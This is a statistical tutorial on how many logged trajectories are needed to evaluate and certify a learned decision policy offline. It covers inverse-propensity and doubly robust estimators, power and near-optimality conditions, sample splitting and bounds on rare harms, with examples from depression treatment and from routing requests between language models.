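# How much logged data an offline evaluation of a learned policy needs: sample size rules based on pilot data

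## Learned policies, logged data and the question of sample size

Offline evaluation, also known as off-policy evaluation, estimates how well a decision rule would perform using records produced by a different rule. It is useful in medicine, where a trial of every new way of treating patients would be slow, expensive or unethical, and in online advertising and news recommendation, where experiments on real users cost money. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), firms typically use it to screen candidate rules on historical data before testing any of them live.

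The same problem comes up with AI systems. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) starts with a team that has trained a new dialogue system offline and must decide whether to replace the deployed one with it. The team has a log of the deployed system's conversations. Because a wrong replacement could do harm, the team wants to know how many logged conversations it needs to have enough evidence for the decision.

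Statistics textbooks explain how to calculate the number of records needed to evaluate a new rule that was fixed in advance. The calculation is harder for a learned rule, because the records used to evaluate it are often the ones it was learned from. *Using Pilot Data to Size Observational Studies* (Rose, Moodie and Shortreed, 2022) gives a procedure for calculating this number from a small pilot sample for learned rules in medical treatment.

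### Policies, logs and values

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the decision maker knows at a decision point to an action. Medical statisticians say *treatment regime* for the same thing. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, give the example of a rule that chooses which language model answers a request, and an invented version of it will serve here. A company runs a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. Its present rule, the *logging policy*, chooses between them partly at random: a simple request goes to either model with probability 1/2, a hard one to the large model with probability 1/4. Users rate each answer from 0 to 10. The *log* is the record of contexts, actions and outcomes, and six entries of it might look like this:

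| Request | Context | Action in the log | Propensity | Outcome | Choice of new policy *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple | small | 0.50 | 8 | small |
| 2 | simple | large | 0.50 | 9 | small |
| 3 | simple | small | 0.50 | 6 | small |
| 4 | hard | small | 0.75 | 3 | large |
| 5 | hard | large | 0.25 | 7 | large |
| 6 | hard | small | 0.75 | 5 | large |

The *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy takes the recorded action, given the context. The average outcome, 6.33, estimates how well the logging policy does. Suppose the engineers propose the policy $d$ in the last column, which sends simple requests to the small model and hard ones to the large model. Only requests 1, 3 and 5 went to the model that $d$ would have chosen. For the other three, the log has no rating of the answer that $d$ would have produced, only a rating of the other model's answer.

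Each row is a *trajectory*, an independent record that runs from the first decision to the outcome. The trajectories here contain one decision each, but others contain several, as when a doctor treating depression prescribes a drug, sees the patient again and adjusts the treatment. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed write a trajectory with $K$ decisions as $(X_1, A_1, \dots, X_K, A_K, Y)$, where $X_k$ is the new information before decision $k$, $A_k$ is the action (one of two options) and $Y$ is the outcome, coded so that higher is better. The history $H_k$ is everything recorded up to decision $k$, and a policy is a sequence of rules $d = (d_1, \dots, d_K)$, each of which chooses an action based on the history so far. The sample size $n$ is the number of trajectories, so a support conversation with twenty turns and one rating at the end counts once.

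To say what "how well $d$ would do" means, statisticians use *potential outcomes*. Write $Y^*(a)$ for the outcome that would follow if, possibly contrary to fact, the action were $a$. Request 1 has two of these. The log shows that $Y^*(\text{small})$ is 8, and nobody will ever see $Y^*(\text{large})$. The potential outcome under a policy, $Y^*(d)$, is the one belonging to the action that $d$ picks, and the *value* of the policy is its mean over the population:

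$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}[Y^*(d)].$$

With several decisions, the definition is the same except that histories are also potential. What the doctor learns at the second visit depends on the first prescription, so $d_2$ acts on the history that $d_1$ would have produced. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest value. A *learned policy* is an estimate of the optimal policy from data, and its value can be lower.

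A policy's value is an average, so it can be high even when the policy serves a minority badly. Some applications need a different measure. For instance, Bourigault and Bourigault certify that 99% of requests stay within a cost budget. The pilot-based procedures all concern the mean.

### When a log carries information about another policy

Three assumptions connect potential outcomes to records.

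*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the recorded action. It fails if the company swaps in a cheaper version of the large model on busy days and logs it under the old name. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed also include the condition that one individual's outcome does not depend on the actions others receive. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) cites vaccination against an infectious disease as a case where this condition fails. It would also fail if the large model became very slow once every hard request went to it.

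*Sequential ignorability* means that, given the recorded history, the logged action does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) interprets this in medicine as requiring the data to capture all the information that clinicians used to choose treatments. *Confounding* occurs when this assumption fails, for example when a doctor picks the gentler drug because a patient looks frail but does not record the frailty. The gentler drug then appears in the records with worse outcomes than it causes.

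*Overlap*, or positivity, means that the logging policy had a positive probability of choosing each action the new policy may take. If the logging policy never sent hard requests to the large model, request 5 could not be in the log, and more records of other kinds would not replace it. Evaluating one given policy requires overlap only for the actions that policy may take. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed require both actions to be possible at every history, which makes sense when the best policy is still to be found. Wang and Tom point out that a model of the treatment effect can extrapolate across a gap in the records, but the result then depends on the model.

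With a single decision, the way the assumptions work together takes three lines:

$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\{Y^*(a) \mid X\}\big|_{a=d(X)}\big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\{Y^*(a) \mid X, A=a\}\big|_{a=d(X)}\big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\{Y \mid X, A=d(X)\}\big].$$

The first line averages within each context and then across contexts. Ignorability justifies the second line because, among requests with the same context, those that got action $a$ have the same average potential outcome as the rest. Overlap guarantees that such requests exist. Consistency replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one. Everything in the last line can be estimated from a large enough log. Schulte and colleagues (2012) prove the corresponding result for any number of decisions in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*.

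Rose, Laber and colleagues (2019) note in *Sample Size Calculations for SMARTs* that ignorability and overlap hold by design in a randomized trial, because treatments are assigned at random. A company that randomizes among its actions and stores the probabilities gets the same benefit for those actions. With ordinary medical records, and with logs of choices that people made for their own reasons, ignorability is an assumption that the data alone cannot confirm.

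### Three estimators of a policy's value

*Outcome regression*, which the machine learning literature calls the direct method, fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the expected outcome for each context and action, then averages its predictions for the actions that $d$ would choose. Suppose $\hat r$, fitted to older records, predicts 7 for a simple request sent to the small model and 6 for a hard request sent to the large one. The table has three requests of each kind, so the estimate of $V(d)$ is 6.5. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of $\hat r$. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that $\hat r$ is usually fitted without regard to $d$, so it may be accurate for the actions that were common in the log and poor for the ones that $d$ chooses.

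*Inverse propensity weighting* does without a model of outcomes. It keeps the trajectories in which the logged action agrees with $d$ and weights each by one over its propensity $p_i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = d(X_i)\}}{p_i}\, Y_i .$$

A hard request has one chance in four of agreeing with $d$ and counts four times when it does, so the estimate is right on average over many logs, but it can be far off for a single small log. Here, requests 1 and 3 have weight 2 and request 5 has weight 4, which gives $(16+12+28)/6 = 9.33$. This is higher than any of the three ratings used, because the weights happen to add up to 8 instead of 6. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 7 but introduces a small bias. With several decisions, the weight is a product of ratios, one per decision, as in the formula in *PERRY* (2025). Wang notes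 that this weight can become enormous on the few episodes that the new policy would have produced.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the regression and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(X_i, d(X_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = d(X_i)\}}{p_i}\,\{Y_i - \hat r(X_i, A_i)\}\right].$$

In the table the predictions average 6.5. The model is too low by 1 on request 1, too high by 1 on request 3 and too low by 1 on request 5, so the correction is $(2-2+4)/6 = 0.67$ and the estimate is 7.17. The method is called doubly robust because only the outcome model or the propensities need to be correct. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average zero, so wrong propensities do no harm. Correct propensities make the weighted errors average to the amount by which the model is off, so adding them removes the model's error on average.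 The estimate also usually varies less than plain weighting because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes.

Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, often neither the reward model nor the model of the logging policy is accurate. Double robustness also does not protect against confounding. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on simulated debt collection, treats weighting and doubly robust estimation as the standard methods. In its simulations, the intervals from a simple doubly robust estimator mostly missed the true value once hidden factors influenced the logged actions.

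### Level, power and the textbook formula

Suppose that $d$ is fixed in advance and that each trajectory contributes an independent number to the estimate $\hat V$, with mean $V(d)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy is compared with a *baseline* $B_0$, a mean outcome treated as a known constant, such as the long-run average under present practice. The policy passes the test if $\hat V$ exceeds $B_0$ by enough. The test's *level* $\alpha$ is the largest probability that $d$ passes when it is no better than $B_0$. Its *power* $1-\phi$ is the probability that $d$ passes when it is better than $B_0$ by some *margin* $\eta$, so $\phi$ is the probability of missing such an improvement. The evaluator has to choose the margin, which is the smallest gain worth detecting.

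For large $n$ the average $\hat V$ has a nearly normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $V(d) = B_0$, the statistic $\sqrt n(\hat V - B_0)/\sigma$ is approximately standard normal, and a test that rejects when the statistic exceeds the quantile $z_{1-\alpha}$ has level $\alpha$. If instead $V(d) = B_0 + \eta$, the same statistic has mean $\sqrt n\,\eta/\sigma$. It then clears the threshold with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\eta/\sigma - z_{1-\alpha})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This probability reaches $1-\phi$ when $\sqrt n\,\eta/\sigma = z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\phi}$, and solving for $n$ gives

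$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\eta}\right)^2 \left(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\phi}\right)^2 .$$

For a 5% significance level and 90% power, the quantiles are 1.645 and 1.282, as in NIST's *Section 9. Reference Tables* (2019). With more decimals in the quantiles, the formula becomes $n = 8.56\,(\sigma/\eta)^2$. If ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and the margin is 0.3 points, the evaluation needs 857 trajectories. Halving the margin to 0.15 raises the number to 3,426.

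Calculators differ in whether they use a one-sided test like this one. The worked example in CUHK's *Sample Size Calculator* gives 32 observations to detect a difference of 0.5 with variance 1, a 5% significance level and 80% power. That matches the result with the two-sided quantile of 1.960, whereas the one-sided formula gives 25.

The $\sigma$ in the formula is the standard deviation of each trajectory's contribution to the estimate, which in logged data differs from the standard deviation of the outcomes. The 857 trajectories would be enough if the new policy itself served the users. Suppose instead that a logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and that outcomes under $d$ have mean 6 and standard deviation 3 in every context. Under inverse propensity weighting, each trajectory contributes either zero or twice its outcome, so the variance rises from 9 to 54 and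 the required sample size rises to 5,139 trajectories. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect outcome model reduces the variance to 18 and the requirement to 1,713.

Developers of language models already have a sample size calculation for benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that relates the difference between two models to the number of test questions. Benchmark makers can use it to decide how many questions to commission. Their task is easier than working from a log because they can put every question to both models and compare the answers in pairs.

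### From fixed comparisons to learned policies

In medicine, the best source of data on treatment policies is the sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART), which randomizes each patient again at every decision point. Statisticians have usually sized these trials for a simple comparison, such as between the mean outcomes under two treatment sequences fixed in advance. Formulas much like the one above are adequate for that purpose. Investigators then learned an optimal policy as an exploratory analysis, with the sample size chosen for the simple comparison, and planned to validate the policy against standard care in a follow-up trial.

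This practice requires two trials instead of one. Rose, Laber and colleagues stress that if the original trial was too small to learn from, investigators may spend the follow-up trial's money on a policy that is far from optimal. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed observe that investigators often did no sample size calculation for observational studies, and they blame this neglect for the many studies that found no statistically significant benefit from tailoring treatment to the patient. A null result from an undersized study could mean either that tailoring does not help or that the study was too imprecise to show that it does.

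Rose, Laber and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to a widespread belief that sizing a trial for a learned policy would require either a prohibitive number of patients or unrealistic assumptions about how the data arise. Laber and colleagues (2016) had already started with the simplest case, a randomized trial with two arms and one decision. They used data from a small pilot study to compute how large the trial had to be both to compare the optimal policy with standard care and to learn a policy nearly as good as the optimal one.

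Rose, Laber and colleagues extended this in 2019 to trials with two decisions, and offered two procedures. One makes strong assumptions about the distribution of the data, so its formula is close to the textbook one and has only one unknown. The other makes few assumptions, resamples pilot data, and tends to require more patients. They also tightened the near-optimality requirement so that it controls the learned policy's actual performance in the population, whereas the earlier work by Laber and colleagues controlled its *estimated* performance.

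Rose, Moodie and Shortreed then developed a procedure for sizing observational studies with any number of decisions. In these studies, investigators have to model the propensities because the design no longer sets them to one half. Rose and colleagues applied the procedure to electronic health records from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health care provider, to size a study on reducing depressive symptoms. The journal version of their work is *Using Pilot Data for Power Analysis of Observational Studies* (2023).

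Recent work on certifying AI policies has mostly assumed a fixed policy or a fixed list of candidates. Wang takes both the new policy and the logging probabilities as given. Bourigault and Bourigault let the operator use the same log to choose from a list of $K$ candidates and to certify the choice, provided that the list did not come from that log. In their setting, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed's procedure has no such list, because it sizes a study that learns the policy from its own trajectories.

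## What the two guarantees promise, and what certifying a policy requires

A study sized by the procedure of Rose, Moodie and Shortreed has to meet two conditions. Write $d^{\text{opt}}$ for the optimal policy and $\hat d_n$ for the policy learned from $n$ trajectories. The *power condition* requires a test of the hypothesis

$$H_0:\; V(d^{\text{opt}}) \le B_0$$

that has level $\alpha$ and rejects $H_0$ with probability at least $1-\phi$ whenever $V(d^{\text{opt}}) \ge B_0 + \eta$. The *near-optimality condition* is

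$$P\{V(\hat d_n) \ge V(d^{\text{opt}}) - \varepsilon\} \ge 1-\zeta .$$

The learned policy may lose at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the best possible policy, except with probability $\zeta$. Both conditions allow a discrepancy that vanishes as $n$ grows, so they are large-sample guarantees. The procedure computes a sample size for each condition, and the study needs the larger of the two.

In their study of depression, the outcome is the negative of a patient's symptom score after a year of treatment. The baseline is $-10$, because a score of 10 or more indicates moderate depression. They set $\eta = 3$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\phi = \zeta = 0.1$. From a pilot of 400 patients, they calculated that the power condition requires 5,230 patients and near-optimality requires 4,276, so they recommended a study of at least 5,230.

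### Three values that are easy to confuse

The hypothesis in the power condition is about $V(d^{\text{opt}})$, a fixed property of the population. Rejecting it means concluding that *some* policy beats the baseline, but does not identify which one.

A company or hospital would release $\hat d_n$, the policy learned from this sample. A different sample would have produced a different policy with a different value, and the probability in the near-optimality condition refers to this variation between samples. $V(\hat d_n)$ can never exceed $V(d^{\text{opt}})$, but it can easily fall below $B_0$.

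Suppose the company that routes requests to a small or a large language model receives ten equally common kinds of request, and that sending everything to the large model gives a mean rating of 7.0, the baseline. The large model scores one point higher than the small one on eight kinds and one point lower on the other two. The optimal policy sends those two kinds to the small model, which raises the mean rating to 7.2. A learned policy that picks the wrong model for three of the ten kinds loses 0.3 points against the optimum, so its mean rating is 6.9. Rejecting $V(d^{\text{opt}}) \le 7.0$ is then correct, but if the company releases the learned policy because of that result, its mean rating falls from 7.0 to 6.9.

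The third value is the value of a *frozen* policy, which someone specified before looking at the test data. This value is a fixed number, like $V(d^{\text{opt}})$, and it is the value of the policy being considered for release, like $V(\hat d_n)$. The textbook formula from the previous section applies to it directly.

Medical researchers have good reason to test the optimal policy, because they often want to know whether tailoring treatment to the patient is worth pursuing, and a positive answer leads to more research before anyone changes practice. Someone who plans to release $\hat d_n$ based on the test needs to conclude instead that $V(\hat d_n) > B_0$.

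Meeting both conditions does not establish that conclusion. With the margins of the depression study, if the optimal policy beats the baseline by 1 point, the near-optimality condition permits a learned policy with a value of $-10$, which is no improvement over the baseline. A test sized by the textbook formula to have 90% power at a margin of 3 passes with probability $\Phi(2.926/3 - 1.645) = 0.25$ when the true margin is 1. The study can therefore approve a policy no better than the baseline one time in four, even when both guarantees hold. Learned policies will usually do better than the worst the condition allows, but neither guarantee ensures this.

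### Raising the threshold

Using $B_0 + \varepsilon$ instead of $B_0$ as the test's threshold closes the gap. Neither Rose, Moodie and Shortreed nor Rose, Laber and colleagues make this argument, but it follows from their two conditions alone.

Let the evaluator test $V(d^{\text{opt}}) \le B_0 + \varepsilon$ at level $\alpha$ and release $\hat d_n$ only if the test rejects. A *false certification* occurs when the test rejects and yet $V(\hat d_n) \le B_0$. The optimal value is a fixed number, so it lies on one side of the new threshold or the other:

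- If $V(d^{\text{opt}}) \le B_0 + \varepsilon$, the hypothesis is true, and the test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$.
- If $V(d^{\text{opt}}) > B_0 + \varepsilon$, a learned policy with $V(\hat d_n) \le B_0$ has lost more than $\varepsilon$ against the optimum. By the near-optimality condition, this happens with probability at most $\zeta$.

For large samples, the probability of a false certification is at most the larger of $\alpha$ and $\zeta$, not their sum, because only one of the two cases can be true. In the depression study, the test would have to show that the optimal value exceeds $-9$, and the error bound would be 10%.

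The bound limits how often the whole procedure certifies a bad policy, but it doesn't limit the fraction of certified policies that are bad. With a 10% bound, a company that runs the procedure on a hundred projects with no good policies can expect up to ten certifications, all of them false.

The argument also requires near-optimality to hold at the planned sample size, which the final test does not check. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed assume that the model of the treatment effects has the right form. If that form is wrong, the learned policy may stay more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum however many records there are. The second procedure of Rose, Laber and colleagues avoids this assumption by defining the "optimal" policy as the one that their learning method would reach with unlimited data, which need not be the best policy there is. The argument above still holds under this definition,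 since it applies to any reference policy whose value the test can bound and the learned policy can approach.

### What the higher threshold costs

To put a price on this, it helps to start with the *regular* case, in which the estimate of the optimal value has an ordinary normal distribution in large samples. Rose, Laber and colleagues work this case out for two-stage randomized trials. They assume, among other things, that linear models describe the outcomes correctly, that the relevant patient characteristics follow normal distributions, and that only a small fraction of patients have treatment effects very close to zero. (Without assumptions of this kind the estimate behaves worse, for reasons that the next section explains.) The estimate then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the textbook formula for a frozen policy also gives the sample size for the power condition. For near-optimality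 they obtain

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\zeta}\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

This formula makes the sample large enough that the *estimate* of the optimal value exceeds the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability only $\zeta$. Learning a near-optimal policy takes fewer records, because the policy's loss shrinks faster than the estimation error. With $n$ records, the error in an action's estimated effect is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the learned policy picks the wrong action mainly for people whose true effect is smaller than this error. If the share of such people is also proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the total loss is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Quadrupling the number of records then halves the estimation error but cuts the loss to a quarter. In simulations of trials that satisfied the assumptions, the learned policy came within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum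 in every repetition, although the target was 90%.

Now let $M$ be the total margin, the advantage of the optimal policy over $B_0$ at which the evaluator wants a good chance of certification. Part of it, $\varepsilon$, goes to the possible loss from learning. The test has to detect the remaining $M - \varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes near-optimality cheaper and the test more expensive, so the smallest sufficient sample is the one at which both formulas give the same number. Setting them equal gives

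$$\varepsilon = M\,\frac{z_{1-\zeta}}{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\phi}+z_{1-\zeta}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{M}\right)^2 (z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\phi}+z_{1-\zeta})^2 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\phi = \zeta = 0.1$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about $0.30M$ and the sample size is $17.7\,(\sigma/M)^2$. A frozen policy needs $8.6\,(\sigma/M)^2$, so certifying a learned policy takes about twice as much data. This ratio slightly understates the difference, because the learned policy's error bound is 10% and the frozen policy's is 5%. Lowering $\zeta$ to 0.05 makes the bounds equal and raises the sample size to $20.9\,(\sigma/M)^2$. However, the near-optimality formula gives a larger sample size than necessary, so the number of samples needed in the regular case lies between the frozen policy's requirement and these figures.

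An evaluator who already planned to meet both of the original conditions may not need a larger sample. In one trial simulated by Rose, Laber and colleagues, with $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the power condition alone required 130 patients and near-optimality required 277. Raising the threshold by 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.7 for the test, which then requires about 265 patients, still fewer than the 277 needed for near-optimality.

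The depression study, by contrast, would have needed more patients. By the regular formulas, its near-optimality condition should have been more demanding than its power condition by a factor of 1.7. But the pilot-based procedure, which doesn't rely on the regular assumptions, required more patients for the power condition. Raising the threshold from $-10$ to $-9$ reduces the margin left for the test from 3 to 2. If the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, as in the textbook formula, it rises from 5,230 patients to roughly 11,800.

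All of this assumes that $\sigma$ is known, and $\sigma$ can differ between a learned policy and a frozen one. In another of the simulated trials, comparing standard care with the best fixed treatment sequence required 251 patients, while comparing it with the optimal policy required 165, because the model-based estimate varied less than a plain average of outcomes. Rose, Laber and colleagues suggest estimating $\sigma$ from a pilot or asking experts for a value. If neither is possible, they suggest using the standard deviation of outcomes under standard care. This substitute is safe only if outcomes vary at least as much under standard care as under the optimal policy, and if the estimate is at least as precise as an average of $n$ outcomes observed under the optimal policy. The second condition can easily fail when the optimal actions are rare in the log.

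### Learning on one part of the log and testing on the rest

An older way to certify a learned policy is to split the trajectories at random, learn a policy from one part, freeze it, and test it on the other. Because the policy was fixed without using the second part, the ordinary test applies to the policy up for release, and the probability of a false certification is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the learning went badly. A poor policy will probably fail the test, in which case the study is wasted but no harmful policy is released.

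The drawback is that no trajectory does both jobs. If the regular formulas size the two parts, the total is

$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{M}\right)^2\left[\frac{z_{1-\zeta}^2}{(\varepsilon/M)^2} + \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\phi})^2}{(1-\varepsilon/M)^2}\right],$$

which is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is about $0.37M$. The total is then $33.6\,(\sigma/M)^2$, with 37% of the trajectories for learning and 63% for testing. For ratings with $\sigma = 3$ and a total margin of 0.3 points, the designs compare as follows.

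| Design | Bound on false certification | Multiple of $(\sigma/M)^2$ | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, threshold $B_0$ | 5% | 8.6 | 857 |
| Learned policy, same records, threshold $B_0+\varepsilon$, $\zeta = 0.10$ | 10% | 17.7 | 1,771 |
| Learned policy, same records, threshold $B_0+\varepsilon$, $\zeta = 0.05$ | 5% | 20.9 | 2,090 |
| Learned policy, separate records for learning and testing | 5% | 33.6 | 3,357 |

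The last row probably overstates the disadvantage of splitting, since its learning part comes from the overcautious near-optimality formula. The table also leaves out an advantage of splitting, which is that its error bound needs only a valid estimate of one fixed policy's value, not the regular assumptions or a correct model of treatment effects. For an AI company with plenty of logged traffic, this advantage probably matters more than the records saved by not splitting. The saving may matter more in a clinical study, where every additional patient is expensive.

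When the data are split, the certificate applies only to the policy that was tested on the held-out records. A policy relearned from all the records afterward would usually be better, because it uses more data, but the certificate would not cover it and no held-out records would remain to test it on.

Marketing researchers face the same planning problem when a firm uses an experiment to decide which customers should get an offer. In *A Sample Size Calculation for Training and Certifying Targeting Policies*, Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2025) consider two goals. The firm may want to train a policy and certify that its expected performance exceeds a threshold, or to train one and certify that it beats a baseline in a statistical test on data not used to train it. Both are difficult because the firm must predict how fast a policy improves with more training data. The paper makes this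 prediction tractable by assuming that customers fall into segments that capture what matters about how they respond to the firm's actions. It illustrates the algorithms with data from a luxury fashion retailer.

Treating the ten kinds of request as segments shows how much the two goals differ. Suppose an experiment sends half the requests of each kind to each model, and ratings vary around their means with standard deviation 3. The true difference between the models is 1, and with $m$ requests of one kind, the observed difference has standard deviation $6/\sqrt m$. The learned policy therefore picks the wrong model for that kind with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt m/6)$. Each mistake lowers the policy's value by 0.1 points, and the optimal policy is 0.2 points above the baseline. Averaged over the samples the experiment could produce, the learned policy beats the baseline when the chance of a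 mistake is below one in five. That takes 26 requests of each kind, or 260 in total.

A company draws only one sample, so a guarantee about the average over samples gives it little assurance. With 260 requests, there is a 32% probability of three or more mistakes, which would make the policy worse than the baseline. Reducing that probability to below 10% takes 520 requests.

Passing an out-of-sample test takes far more data. For a 90% chance of getting all ten kinds right, the company needs 1,920 requests for learning. It then has to show on new records that the policy is better. The usual experiment gives half the customers to the old policy and half to the new one, and compares totals. In the example, this would take at least 7,708 requests to detect an advantage of 0.2 points with 90% power. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020) observe in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*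 that two policies cannot differ in performance on customers for whom they recommend the same action, so including those customers only adds noise to the comparison. The learned policy disagrees with the baseline on only two of the ten kinds. Randomizing between the two models and comparing them on those kinds alone reduces the number to 1,542. Learning and testing together then take 3,462 requests, more than thirteen times as many as the first goal.

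Comparing actions in the same log also avoids the need for a separate figure for the baseline, $B_0$. The power condition treats $B_0$ as known, so a company that has only an estimate of it has to allow for the extra error.

Simester and colleagues also point out that an experiment that randomizes actions can evaluate any policy, including ones devised later. A held-out log can therefore be used to test many candidates, but reusing it reintroduces selection bias. If twenty useless policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. A company that keeps adjusting its policy until it does well on the held-out test has in effect learned from the test data.

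### A better average and a rare severe harm

Every guarantee so far is about a mean. Suppose a new policy for a support assistant raises the average rating by 0.3 points, but in one conversation out of 10,000 it gives advice that seriously injures someone. If these conversations are rated 0, they lower the policy's value by less than 0.001. The policy passes the test, and the certificate is correct because the policy does beat the baseline on average.

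Near-optimality doesn't rule out harmful answers either. With a total margin of 0.3, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ was about 0.09 points. If a harmful answer loses 7 points, a learned policy can give one in more than 1% of conversations and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

One response is to include the harm in the outcome, for example by scoring an injury as $-1{,}000$. This lowers the mean for the policy above by about 0.1 points. But it also raises the standard deviation of the outcome from 3 to about 10.5, so a given margin requires twelve times as many records. The planner is unlikely to notice this, because there is a 92% chance that no injury occurs among 857 conversations handled by the new policy. In that case, the estimated standard deviation will still be about 3, and the estimated mean will not reflect the harm. Someone also has to choose the penalty, and if certification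 depends on whether an injury counts as $-1{,}000$ or $-100{,}000$, the certificate partly reflects that choice.

It is more informative to bound the rate of the harm directly. If each trajectory independently has probability $p$ of a harmful event, the probability of seeing none in $n$ trajectories is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05:

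$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 857 clean trajectories, enough to certify the mean of a frozen policy, the harm could still occur in 1 of every 286 conversations. Bounding its rate at 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trajectories with no events, or about 474,000 if one event occurs. Even a policy whose true rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the bound, has a 26% chance of producing at least one event in 300,000 trajectories and so failing to meet the bound.

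Only trajectories in which the new policy's actions were taken count toward this requirement. In a log that chose between two actions with equal probability, half of the single-decision records qualify, so getting 300,000 qualifying records takes 600,000 logged ones. For a learned policy, the records must also be held out, because a policy chosen partly for its good results on one set of records tends to look safer on that set than it is.

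An evaluator can require a policy to pass both tests, one for the mean and one for the harm rate, without correcting for multiple testing. If the policy's true mean or harm rate is unacceptable, it passes the corresponding test with probability at most 5%, so it passes both with probability at most 5%. The test that needs more data determines the sample size, and for severe harms this will nearly always be the harm rate test.

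Some methods replace the mean altogether. *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (2023) proposes *limit curves*, which give, for each probability, a level that an individual's loss under the policy will stay below with at least that probability. Such a curve would show if 1% of users fared very badly under a policy with a good average. Bounding much rarer losses still requires a large sample. Without assumptions about the shape of the tail, the natural upper limit for all but 1 in 100,000 losses is the largest loss in the sample. That limit is high enough with 95% confidence only if $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$ for $p = 1/100{,}000$, which again requires about 300,000 trajectories.

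## Why the value of the best policy is hard to estimate

Suppose that everyone in a population gets either a reference action or one alternative, and that the alternative changes the mean outcome by $\psi$. The best policy uses the alternative if $\psi$ is positive and the reference action otherwise, so its gain is $\max(0,\psi)$. The obvious estimate of this gain, the *plug-in* estimate, puts an estimate $\hat\psi$ in place of $\psi$. If $\hat\psi$ is normal with mean $\psi$ and standard error $s$, the plug-in estimate has mean

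$$\mathbb{E}\max(0,\hat\psi) = \psi\,\Phi(\psi/s) + s\,\Phi'(\psi/s),$$

where $\Phi'$ is the normal density. At $\psi=0$ this equals $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40 standard errors, although the true gain is zero. Half of all samples give a negative $\hat\psi$, which the maximum turns into zero. The other half give a positive $\hat\psi$, and nothing cancels those errors. The bias fades as $\psi$ moves away from zero in either direction:

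| Distance of $\psi$ from zero, in standard errors | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward bias, in standard errors | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

Collecting more data shrinks $s$, so any fixed nonzero $\psi$ moves to the right in this table and its bias soon becomes negligible. When $\psi$ is exactly zero, the bias stays at 0.40 standard errors at any sample size.

This bias does little harm to a one-sided test when the policy makes a single choice. The plug-in estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors only when $\hat\psi$ does, which happens 5% of the time when $\psi=0$. The bias does more harm when a policy makes many choices. Suppose now that the company routing ten equally common kinds of request has two models that are equally good on all ten. With 1,920 requests, the estimated difference on each kind has a standard error of 0.43 points, so each of the ten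 estimated gains is 0.17 points too high on average. Averaging over the kinds reduces the random error to 0.08 points but leaves the bias at 0.17, nearly as large as the real gain of 0.2 in the earlier example. If the company tests the learned policy on the same records as though it had been fixed in advance, the policy will pass a test with a nominal level of 5% more than half the time. More requests do not lower that rate, because the bias and the random error shrink in proportion.

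### The kink at zero

The usual large-sample argument replaces a function of an estimate with its tangent at the true value, because a linear function of a normal estimate is also normal. But $\max(0,\psi)$ has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has no tangent at zero. The error of the plug-in estimate, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, is approximately normal if $\psi$ is positive and approaches zero if $\psi$ is negative. At $\psi=0$, it is zero half the time and otherwise follows the right half of a normal curve.

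An estimator is *non-regular* if its large-sample distribution changes when the true parameters shift by an amount of size $1/\sqrt n$. An analyst with $n$ records cannot reliably detect shifts that small, and so cannot tell which distribution applies. This problem does not affect a policy fixed before the test, because its value involves no maximum.

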